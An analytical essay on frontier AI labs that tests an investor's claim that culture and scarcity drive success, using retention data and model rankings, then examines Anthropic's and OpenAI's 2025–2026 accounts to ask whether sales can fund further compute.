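His argument has four parts, and any of them could be wrong without the others.

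| Part of the argument | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| A mission attracts researchers | People join and stay despite better offers |
| Scarcity forces a lab to pick one priority | Labs that were short of money early on are more focused, and do better for it |
| A stable team builds up know-how | A lab's models get worse, relative to its rivals', after senior people leave |
| Too much money too early weakens all of this | The richest young labs disappoint |

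### An investor remembers Anthropic's first round

Midha's main example is Anthropic. Most of the 21 investors who turned it down asked what GPT-3 was, according to Podcast Digest, and the founders settled for $100 million instead of the $500 million they had wanted. Midha says they made coding their one priority because a model that programs well can speed up every other kind of work on a computer.

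Midha told this story in spring 2026, when he was an investor in the company and its success was already clear. His Latent Space interviewer mentioned a different explanation, that Anthropic got lucky when one Claude model happened to be slightly better at code, and the company noticed and invested. Midha replied that luck favours the prepared mind, which is compatible with both explanations. A plan or budget from 2021 that put coding first would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

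The hardship was also relative. A hundred million dollars is a lot for a company with nothing to sell, and about a year later Anthropic raised another $580 million, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried and his companies. In all, it raised nearly $700 million before releasing its first product, Claude, in 2023.

Scarcity might explain why Anthropic focused on one thing, but not why that choice worked. Coding happened to suit reinforcement learning, and a lab under the same pressure that focused only on essays would probably have done worse. Other labs may well have picked a single priority after investors refused them and still failed, but nobody interviews their founders about it.

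### Nineteen colleagues

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI and later co-led Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs at the time. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he blamed the failure on Google's internal market, in which researchers spent credits on chips. AMP borrowed its scheduling method from this market.

The price of a chip rose and fell with demand, which worked for small experiments. But anyone who wanted to run a giant job, Luan said, had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. If each of 19 colleagues independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them do is

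0.8<sup>19</sup> ≈ 1.4 percent

and even if each is 95 percent likely to agree, it is only 38 percent. Luan thought Google should have given half of its chips to Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. He believed Google would then have crushed OpenAI.

*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) describes Google's Meena as briefly the best language model in the world. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 65 times as many parameters. A gap that large looks more like a decision about what to focus on than a difference in skill.

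The credit market also had benefits. Anna Goldie, a former Google researcher, said colleagues pooled credits and used each other's while somebody was asleep or on holiday, which she thought brought people together (Advisor Perspectives, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). Google was also working from the bottom up when it produced the transformer, so its habits may have helped it find the idea, even though they made it slow to scale it.

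In 2023 Google merged Brain with the more top-down DeepMind and made Gemini the top priority. Tom McGrath, who left that year, said that working on Gemini brought compute and promotion, while researchers who worked on other things risked getting no chips at all. Google thus got its researchers to focus on one project by rationing chips, without the poverty that Midha thinks a lab needs.

A single priority helps a lab only when it is the right one, and Google still missed things under the new system. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier and felt that Google gave post-training too little compute. He left in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI. Andrew Dai found that Gemini could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game, concluded that he would never get the chips to fix it, and started a company instead. Founders have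 good reason to say that their old employer missed something, but reinforcement learning has since become central to training, which supports Antonoglou's view.

### What it takes to keep a researcher

By 2025 the labs were bidding for people much as they bid for chips. Sequoia's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and apparently billions for a very few. Unlike footballers, who sign for several years, AI researchers can leave at any time, so a lab that hires a star has to keep outbidding everyone else.

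If a mission keeps people at a company, Anthropic should lose fewer of them than its rivals. SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks careers, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its staff over two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic was only two points ahead of DeepMind, which fell further behind the following year. Anthropic's employees also owned shares that were rising very quickly in value, which gave them a reason to stay whether or not they cared about the mission.

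Midha's own experience at Periodic Labs gives evidence both for and against the view that culture is the limit. Several people agreed to join and then took better-paid jobs elsewhere. When Periodic had a technical breakthrough, they wanted to come back, and he refused. They had first chosen money over the mission, which became attractive to them later because the company was succeeding.

When Goldie was about to leave Google, the company promised her more compute. She left anyway, co-founded Ricursive Intelligence and raised $335 million. She found that she could get about as much compute outside Google, and she no longer needed ten layers of managers to approve how she used it. Large labs could once keep ambitious researchers more easily because only large labs could pay for their experiments. Investors have weakened that advantage by funding researchers who leave.

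In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years and took three senior colleagues with him to a start-up, Discovery Loop. None of the eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper now works at Google, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*. Anthropic loses people too. Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi reported in *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation* that former Anthropic researchers were seeking $175 million for Mirendil, a lab for scientific research. A strong mission may still determine who replaces the people who leave to start their own labs, even if it can't stop them leaving.

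### Rich from the start

Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) come closest to fitting Midha's warning about early money. Former OpenAI leaders founded both, and Sequoia listed them among the new labs that claimed talent as their advantage over raw compute. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. Within months its co-founder Andrew Tulloch had gone to Meta, and in January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. SSI raised money at a $32 billion valuation, and its co-founder Daniel Gross also left for Meta.

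Neither Thinking Machines nor SSI has challenged the leaders. In November 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on a benchmark index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), while the best models scored above 60. But it is a small open model and does well for its size, so the score is a poor guide to what the company could do at full scale. SSI said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so its lack of ordinary products is weak evidence of failure.

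Both companies were also well funded only by start-up standards. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, according to New Market Pitch's *What Anthropic’s $65B Series H Signals for Frontier AI* (2026), more than 30 times what Thinking Machines raised in its first round. A young lab with $2 billion and no leading model may have a weak culture, or it may be unable to afford a frontier training run.

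Meta and xAI are better tests because they had far more compute, and a shortage of money or chips doesn't explain why they struggled. Meta's open Llama models started well and then fell behind. xAI got so little work out of its chips, and its Grok models lagged so far, that it could rent a whole data centre to Anthropic.

### Why a rival can't just copy the rules

If a lab's growth is limited by how it works, its managers could in principle read about Anthropic and copy its practices. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012), the economists Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson explained why this tends to fail. They argue that many good practices rest on promises no court could enforce, which is why some firms stay ahead of similar rivals who can see exactly what they do.

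Toyota is the usual example. A worker there who notices a fault can pull a cord that stops the production line, but people do this only if they believe managers will thank them for it. A rival can install the same cord in a week, but its workers may need to see managers respond well for years before they trust that they can pull it.

In a lab, such a promise might be that a researcher will have 1,000 chips next quarter. Managers can gain by breaking it, for instance by giving the chips to a flagship model that is running late. It pays them to keep their word if

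gain from breaking the promise now ≤ value of trust per quarter × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on the next quarter compared with this one. Suppose trust is worth 1 unit a quarter and breaking the promise would gain 3 units at once. At a δ of 0.8 the right-hand side is 4, so the promise holds. At 0.7 it is 2.3, and the chips go to the flagship.

δ falls when researchers are likely to leave soon, or when managers think that the next release will decide everything. Both have been true since 2023. Dai told Bloomberg that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. The pause may well have been right for Gemini. But anyone who saw it would discount the next promise of compute, and the start-ups that several of these researchers founded offered the thing Google could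 no longer promise credibly.

Gibbons and Henderson also stress that people have to understand what a promise covers. "Safety first" might mean delaying a release by a week or cancelling it, and employees learn which from what the company did last time. New employees didn't see what it did, and they make up at least two-thirds of the staff at a lab that has tripled in size in a year.

Culture is a plausible limit because a good culture takes time to build and can't be bought. If so, a lab with a bad culture should need years to recover.

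### Written off in August

On 5 August 2026 Google replaced DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, became its chair, and his deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report, says Google had delayed its new flagship by two months because it still trailed rivals at tasks such as coding. In April Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had urged hundreds of employees to move faster.

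Two days after the reshuffle, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had zero chance of ever leading again. They rejected the argument that new leaders could start afresh because, in their view, the real problem was a culture that was "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid". They pointed out that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but was not allowed to release it, and that more than a fifth of Google's new AI chips through 2027 would go to Anthropic.

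The prediction held for less than 12 weeks. On 30 September, Gemini 4 Argon drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, scoring 23 points more than Google's previous model of its class (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 18 November, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Neon matched the best Claude models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task or less.

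Argon appeared eight weeks after the reshuffle, so Google must have done much of the work under Hassabis, and the new leadership can't take much of the credit. The supposedly hopeless organisation was already building a model that would catch up with the leaders while senior people were leaving. This weakens the claim that a stable team is essential, although the departures may still hurt the generation after Gemini 4.

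Google did not narrow its ambitions either. The Chinese site Ifeng Tech (2026) reviewed DeepMind's releases in the weeks before December and found tools for voice, video, virtual worlds and agent hosting alongside the new models. Under Midha's theory, a lab in trouble would need to drop most of this work.

A forecaster who ignored culture would have done better. FutureSearch, writing before Gemini 4, found Google's best models about 15 points behind but noted that its last two flagships had each gone straight to first place. Rankings change partly because labs release models at different times, and a lab usually looks best just after a launch. Google led in February, was eighth or ninth in August by Kan and colleagues' count, and led again in October. Its culture surely didn't deteriorate and recover that fast.

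People often infer a company's culture from its results. The management scholar Phil Rosenzweig called this the halo effect. Observers call a firm focused while it is winning and rigid when it starts to lose. Xiao Yuan (2026), also of Ifeng, recalled Hassabis telling *Fortune* early in 2026 that Gemini 3 had succeeded because of speed, focus and as little infighting as possible. Half a year later, commentators blamed slowness and infighting for Gemini's decline. A fair test would be to rate each lab's culture first, perhaps from staff surveys, and then compare the ratings with the models it released a year later.

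Some of what looked like timidity at Google may also have been good business. Kan and colleagues estimated that Gemini earned revenue at a rate of $12 billion a year, while Google's outside sales of chips and AI services could reach about $200 billion by the end of 2027. Selling scarce chips to a rival may therefore make commercial sense, though Google's researchers would still find the company a frustrating place to work.

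Meta's recovery cost more and is less complete. It offered researchers pay comparable to professional athletes', bought 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, and brought in Scale's chief executive to run its new lab. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from mid-2026, reports that morale was at a historic low and that Meta was "drafting" employees to produce training data. But the models improved. On 2 September Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's fourth release in five months, came third on the index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)).

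In October Meta announced its next model in *Muse Wonder* (2026), calling it the leader on personal and professional agents. Artificial Analysis placed it eighth in one of its rankings of work tasks, level with Claude Fable 5.1 within the margins of error. Still, a lab with unhappy staff, most of whose stars came for the money, had matched one of Anthropic's September models there.

xAI improved too. *The Warring States Period* credits Grok 4.5 partly to data from Cursor, though it didn't count the model as truly frontier. By late October Grok 4.7 was slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on one test of office work. So xAI fixed part of its problem by buying context, which suggests that not all of the problem was culture.

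Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for failed attempts out of other businesses and try again. Cultural problems may delay them by a year, but don't stop them from competing. A start-up may get only one or two attempts before its investors lose patience, and its founders can't easily replace each other. A falling-out between co-founders could end the lab even if it has enough chips for the next model. I therefore expect culture to limit young labs most, which are roughly the kind Midha invests in.

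### Leaving over safety

Midha's strongest claim for Anthropic is that its people believe in building AI safely and hold the company to it. Midha thinks a culture should be judged by its actions, and by that standard Anthropic did well in early 2026. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for drones that choose and kill targets without a human. The government then blacklisted it, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, according to Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*.

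The contract was worth at most 1.4 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which was $14 billion in February. Being cut off from other defence contractors could have cost much more. Yet run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May, so the refusal did not visibly harm growth. Amodei took a real risk by refusing, but the company has not had to choose between its mission and most of its income.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but stayed. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied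 that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

A few resignations can't show how common such doubts are. They also don't show that the mission has failed, since a company full of people who care about safety should expect some of them to leave in protest. It would be more worrying if safety researchers were leaving faster than other employees, or if Anthropic could no longer hire good ones.

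Neither company's models suffered in the short run. In November, only these two companies had models ahead of Google's best. Robinson and Midha evidently mean different things by culture. A lab can be careless about risk and still be very good at releasing models, and the carelessness might even help for a while.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. If many do, those who stay will worry less about safety on average. They may get along better and quit less often, so staff retention could improve while the mission that Midha credits with Anthropic's success disappears.

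## Whether sales can pay for the next round of compute

A lab that keeps its best researchers still has to pay for their chips. If sales bring in enough money, it can buy its next round of compute without investors or lenders. Otherwise, it can grow only as fast as they will fund it. Outsiders can now use Anthropic's accounts to work out roughly which case it is in, but for OpenAI they have to rely mostly on leaks.

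### The accounts, with and without the paper losses

Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Sacra. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that this was 12 times its 2024 revenue, which puts 2024 revenue at about $380 million. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to Fortune (2026), about a fifteenth of revenue in the same quarter of 2026.

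In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $2.545 billion, or $1.72 of compute for each dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it had $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute.

The table covers the first three quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars. The revenue and operating results come from Sacra and from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-half compute bill comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The other figures follow by subtraction. Compute includes both research and serving customers.

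| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Other operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | 3.39 | 3.01 | −1.67 |
| Second | 11.56 | 5.56 | 5.02 | +0.97 |
| Third | 16.96 | 9.86 | 7.66 | −0.57 |

These quarterly accounts are unaudited, and a temporary discount on compute makes the second quarter look slightly better than it was. According to Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*, SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June while its Colossus capacity came online.

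Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, which made headlines in November, was much larger than any operating loss because about $21.9 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the note, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though it pays nobody. A similar charge of $34 billion made up most of its $42 billion net loss in 2025. Computing costs can't have been the main cause of the third-quarter loss, as Rubio-Licht (2026) wrote they were in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, because the whole compute bill was less than half that loss.

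Some of the operating costs don't use cash either. Third-quarter costs include $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, and Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares. Nolan reported that without these items, operating profit was 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. That 15 percent is about $2.5 billion, close to the $2.7 billion of cash that operations brought in during the third quarter (the nine-month total of $6.6 billion minus the $3.9 billion Mowshowitz counted for the first half). Paying staff in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks, but it doesn't reduce the cash available for chips.

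OpenAI's record looks much worse. Its audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show that it lost $20.92 billion on operations and $60.4 billion overall, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The costs included $5.7 billion for sales and marketing. Someone familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the true loss was $8 billion, a figure Prof G Media could not reconcile with the accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $5.7 billion in revenue and spent $12.1 billion on research and on delivering its products, according to figures Zitron collected. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion.

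### How fast the loop can pay for itself

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A simple model gives the growth that sales alone could support. Suppose a lab spends C dollars on compute in a quarter. Each of those dollars brings in v dollars of revenue and comes with o dollars of other costs, such as salaries. At the end of the quarter the lab has

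v × C − o × C = (v − o) × C

to spend on compute in the next one. If v − o is above 1, the lab can buy more compute each quarter without outside money. If it is below 1, the lab has to buy less. Over a year, compute multiplies by (v − o)<sup>4</sup>.

Other costs strongly affect how fast compute can grow. With v at 1.72, as in Anthropic's third quarter, compute could quadruple in a year if o were 0.3, but would barely grow if o were 0.7. The last three rows of the table use Anthropic's own figures. "Adjusted" figures exclude share-based pay and the donation charge.

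| Case | v | o | Growth per quarter | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low other costs | 1.72 | 0.30 | × 1.42 | × 4.1 |
| High other costs | 1.72 | 0.70 | × 1.02 | × 1.1 |
| Second quarter, adjusted | 2.08 | 0.68 | × 1.40 | × 3.8 |
| Third quarter, as reported | 1.72 | 0.78 | × 0.94 | × 0.8 |
| Third quarter, adjusted | 1.72 | 0.46 | × 1.26 | × 2.5 |

The adjusted figures are the better guide to what Anthropic can afford because the model is about cash. On third-quarter terms, sales could pay for compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's compute has grown fourfold a year since 2023, and keeping up that pace would take outside capital or better margins.

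Still, growth of 2.5 times a year is enough to cover the spending Anthropic has already committed to. If compute spending grew by 26 percent a quarter from $9.86 billion, the next four quarters would cost about $72 billion, and sales would cover all of it. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months to September 2027 were slightly less, at $69.8 billion in its filing of 2 November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This requires v to stay at 1.72, which means revenue must also grow by 26 percent every quarter.

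OpenAI is nowhere near paying its own way. If the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 was triple the year before, as Epoch AI reported, it spent about $17 billion in 2025. The model has a shortcut for such cases, because v − o always equals 1 plus the operating result divided by compute. Even with the smaller loss of $8 billion,

v − o = 1 − 8 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.5

so OpenAI's sales in 2025 would have paid for half as much compute in 2026, when it planned to buy three times as much. With the full operating loss the answer is negative, and sales would not have covered the other costs, let alone any chips.

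Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, but this hardly affects the comparison. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). The cloud company's cut therefore raises both v and o at Anthropic and cancels out in the difference between them.

### Delays, discounts and the next dollar

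The model assumes that a lab pays for compute one quarter before it can spend the revenue. The accounts don't establish that delay, and the result depends heavily on it. If the money takes six months to come back, growth of 26 percent per round means compute grows only 1.6 times a year. If it takes six weeks, the same margin supports more than sixfold annual growth. Large supplier deposits lengthen the delay, as do data centres that open late while rent is already due on their chips. Customers who pay in advance shorten it. Anthropic could increase its compute bill by 77 percent in the third quarter, far more than the model allows, and still take in more cash from its operations than it spent on them, partly because much of the new compute earned revenue in the same quarter that Anthropic paid for it.

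Price changes can quickly alter v. Nolan reported that cheaper new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. If token prices fell by 10 percent and customers bought no more tokens, v would drop from 1.72 to 1.55, and the growth that sales could support would drop from 2.5 times a year to 1.4 times.

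Anthropic's compute could get cheaper, though, which would let sales support faster growth. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace this with long-term capacity as its own leased sites open. If the short-term compute cost 50 percent more than it would have under a long contract, replacing it would save about $1.7 billion a quarter, and sales could then support about fivefold growth a year. The 50 percent figure is a guess, but the premium is probably not small, since Anthropic gave it as the main reason for its shrinking margin.

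The model also uses an average, but a lab deciding whether to expand needs to know how much the next dollar of compute will bring in. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's compute bill rose by $2.2 billion and its revenue by $6.8 billion, or $3.14 of revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Between the second and third, the bill rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or only $1.26 per extra dollar. Because other costs also rose, the extra $4.3 billion of compute added only about $350 million to adjusted profit.

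### Each model as a business of its own

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei have both argued that the labs' underlying business is healthy despite annual losses. They say each model earns back more than it cost to develop, but the lab spends more than that surplus on a bigger successor. In Amodei's simplified example, which Dubach discusses in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, every model earns twice its training cost. The table combines that assumption with training costs that quadruple each year. Earnings are in billions of dollars, after subtracting the cost of serving customers.

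| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | The lab's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 | −32 |

Each model earns twice what it cost, yet the lab's losses keep growing because it quadruples its spending every year. If it spent $16 billion again in the fourth year instead of $64 billion, it would make a profit of $16 billion. Under the self-financing condition, models that return twice their cost can pay for at most a doubling.

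Understanding AI compares AI labs to a chain of shops. Each new shop loses money at first and makes a profit later, so a chain that keeps opening shops can report record losses even though the business is sound. But a shop can trade for decades once it has found its customers, while a model may have only a few months before a rival releases something better. Dubach adds that open models can shorten the time a model can sell at a high price.

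Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the argument on GPT-5. They could not separate one model's income from the rest of OpenAI's, so they counted everything the company sold between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and its replacement in December. Revenue was about $6 billion, and the compute to serve customers cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion (a margin of roughly 30 percent). The salaries, marketing and administration needed to run the business used up nearly all of that profit.

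In the four months before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development. Over their four months at the top, GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it made $500 million of gross profit a month, which recovered about 40 percent of that sum before subtracting salaries and marketing. Recovering all of it would have taken ten months at that rate, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three.

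Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they chose those four months for convenience. Some of the $5 billion paid for work that helped later models, and some of the research behind GPT-5 predated that period. Their result also depends on how one treats free ChatGPT users, who took up 40 to 50 percent of the compute for serving users. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving its paying users and had $13.1 billion in revenue, a margin of about 66 percent on paying customers before Microsoft's share. Serving free users is partly a form of advertising, and OpenAI has begun to show some of them ads, so they may start to bring in revenue.

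Anthropic's later figures support Amodei better. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If PitchBook is right that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44 percent in the second quarter of 2026, its gross profit for that quarter alone was $5.1 billion. Models released in 2026 brought in part of that, and the $4.1 billion leaves out researchers' salaries, but the models Anthropic trained in 2025 have probably paid for themselves. Anthropic also made an operating profit in the second quarter while paying to train their successors.

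So the argument fails for OpenAI in late 2025 and probably holds for Anthropic in 2026. The two cases differ in how quickly sales grew after the labs spent the money. Anthropic was a much larger company when it sold its models than when it trained them. A lab can count on such growth only while its revenue keeps multiplying, and the model it is training now will cost far more than $4.1 billion.

### Whether revenue follows compute

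Midha says that new capacity improved Anthropic's models within 60 to 90 days and then raised its revenue. If a lab could rely on this pattern, it could borrow to buy chips and count on repaying the debt from sales. OpenAI's history appears to fit. According to the company's own figures, which Epoch AI used to estimate its compute, the power capacity of its data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI's revenue also tripled in 2024, and You and Bye's estimates imply that its revenue run rate grew from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion during 2025.

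Anthropic's accounts are a harder test because they give spending and revenue for the same periods. From the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026,

revenue grew 13.1 times = compute spending 4.3 times × revenue per dollar of compute 3.0 times

More compute therefore accounts for a fourfold rise in revenue, and the rest came from a tripling of revenue per dollar of compute. Better models explain part of that tripling, since customers pay more for a model that can finish the job. Anthropic may also have given customers a larger share of its chips, or kept the chips busier. Those last two gains are limited, because a lab can move a chip from research to customers only once.

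The order of events in 2026 also partly contradicts Midha. You and Bye attribute that year's surge to coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, and the company rented Colossus from SpaceX only after that.

The SpaceX deal can be used to test the rule in the direction Midha intended. The new capacity began to arrive in May and June, so the models should have improved between July and September, and revenue should have jumped soon afterwards. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May, had reached $65 billion by the end of July, and stood at $80 billion at the end of October. It rose by $6 billion to $9 billion a month before August, depending on when in May the first figure applies, but by only $5 billion a month after that, so the expected jump did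 not occur. This one case doesn't disprove the rule, though a lender should not rely on it. Growth might have slowed further without the extra chips, and Anthropic may have used many of them for research that has yet to reach customers.

Better evidence would come from changes in compute that have nothing to do with demand, such as data centre delays caused by storms, faulty equipment or missed deadlines. If a lab's revenue fell behind its forecast a few months after each such delay, but not when sites opened on time, the lack of compute would have to be the cause. Labs have records of these delays and their revenue, but outsiders see only the occasional public delay, like the one at Lambda's site in Texas.

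### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think the labs will run out of paying customers before they run out of anything else. Ed Zitron, the best known of them, argued in 2025 on his site Where's Your Ed At that even answering customers' requests loses money. Anthropic's second quarter makes that very hard to maintain, because its revenue exceeded all its costs, including research. SpaceX's discount doesn't change this. Even if SpaceX had charged nothing for two months, paying the full rate of $1.25 billion a month would have turned the $974 million operating profit into a loss of about $1.5 billion. Anthropic was almost certainly spending more than that on research, so serving customers would still have been profitable.

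Zitron's case is stronger on OpenAI. OpenAI started the year with more compute than Anthropic and gave its users looser limits, yet its revenue grew by about 18 percent in the second quarter while Anthropic's grew by 144 percent. If a lack of chips were holding both labs back, the one with more chips should not have grown so much more slowly. OpenAI recovered over the summer. Its annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye, up from $27 billion in the second quarter. But in spring it was short of demand from paying customers, or at least of products that people would pay more for.

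Anthropic's commitments show how much demand it will need. After the first year they average about $117 billion a year through 2030. If other costs stay at 46 cents per dollar of compute, Anthropic has to earn

$117 billion × 1.46 ≈ $171 billion a year

to pay those bills out of sales. In June 2026 the whole generative AI industry was earning at a rate of about $175 billion a year, according to an Exponential View estimate that You and Bye cite. Anthropic would therefore need about as much revenue as every company in its industry put together had that summer. It could get by with less if it used its rights to cancel some contracts.

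Most of Anthropic's revenue can also disappear faster than its bills. About 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage, and the company warns investors that much of this comes without long-term commitments. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of total revenue. Another 5 to 7 percent came from customers breaking Anthropic's rules, and the company would lose that money if it enforced them.

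Anthropic's growth has come largely from customers who already used Claude. Its net revenue retention is about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year ago now pay about nine times as much as they did then. The 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 over the past year averaged $2.2 million each. If they multiplied their spending by nine again, the average would be almost $20 million and the total about $235 billion. Some software companies and banks might well spend that much, especially if models take over work they now pay people to do, but it is hard to believe that all 11,900 customers would.

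But people have predicted saturation every year, and so far they have been wrong. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that each new level of ability may open its own market, bringing in new customers as growth in the previous market levels off. They also note that sales would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many firms have barely begun to use them. However, they saw the first signs of slower growth during 2026, when the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

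### What slowed Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The company added $5.4 billion in revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Cape Fear Advisors found that this was the first time that the amount added had fallen in the company's published record. Growth was limited either by customer demand or by how much Anthropic could supply.

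Anthropic spent 77 percent more on compute but got only 47 percent more revenue. Part of that gap comes from higher compute prices rather than weak demand, because half of the bill was for short-term compute, which costs more than long-term compute. How much compute Anthropic gained depends on the size of the short-term premium, which it has not disclosed. The table restates the third quarter at long-term prices.

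| Premium on short-term compute | Increase in compute over the second quarter | Change in revenue per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | −17% |
| 25% | 59% | −8% |
| 50% | 47% | About 0 |
| 100% | 32% | +11% |

With a premium of 50 percent, compute and revenue grew at the same rate, as one would expect of a lab that sells everything it can produce. Each unit of compute earned a sixth less than before if there was no premium. The table values all second-quarter compute as if Anthropic had bought it at long-term prices, which is not quite right because some of it was discounted capacity from SpaceX.

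A large premium is plausible. In the third quarter, a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that this matches the amount Anthropic spent on short-term compute. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed that the two sums are the same money. If they are, most of the short-term compute came from a deal that Anthropic signed during a shortage, when it had little bargaining power.

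Limited capacity probably did more than weak demand to slow Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. A company that is short of customers has no reason to rent expensive chips at short notice, and Claude's users were still running into limits in November. Contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned also rose from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion during the quarter, so businesses were signing up for more. The price cuts are the main evidence of weak demand, because a company with more demand than it can serve does not usually offer discounts. However, it may charge less for a new model that needs less compute per answer.

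The evidence from the autumn is less clear. Anthropic's run rate rose by 23 percent in the three months to October, below the 26 percent a quarter it needs for sales to fund its growth at third-quarter margins. In late November, rents for the newest chips fell, and Parekh wrote that Anthropic had handed some chips back. It might have done so because cheaper long-term capacity had arrived, which was its stated plan, or because it had fewer customers to serve than it expected.

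Even so, the gloomier forecasts look too low. Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September would total $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing, or $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. October's run rate was $80 billion, so revenue would have to stop growing almost immediately for the total to be as low as $81.7 billion.

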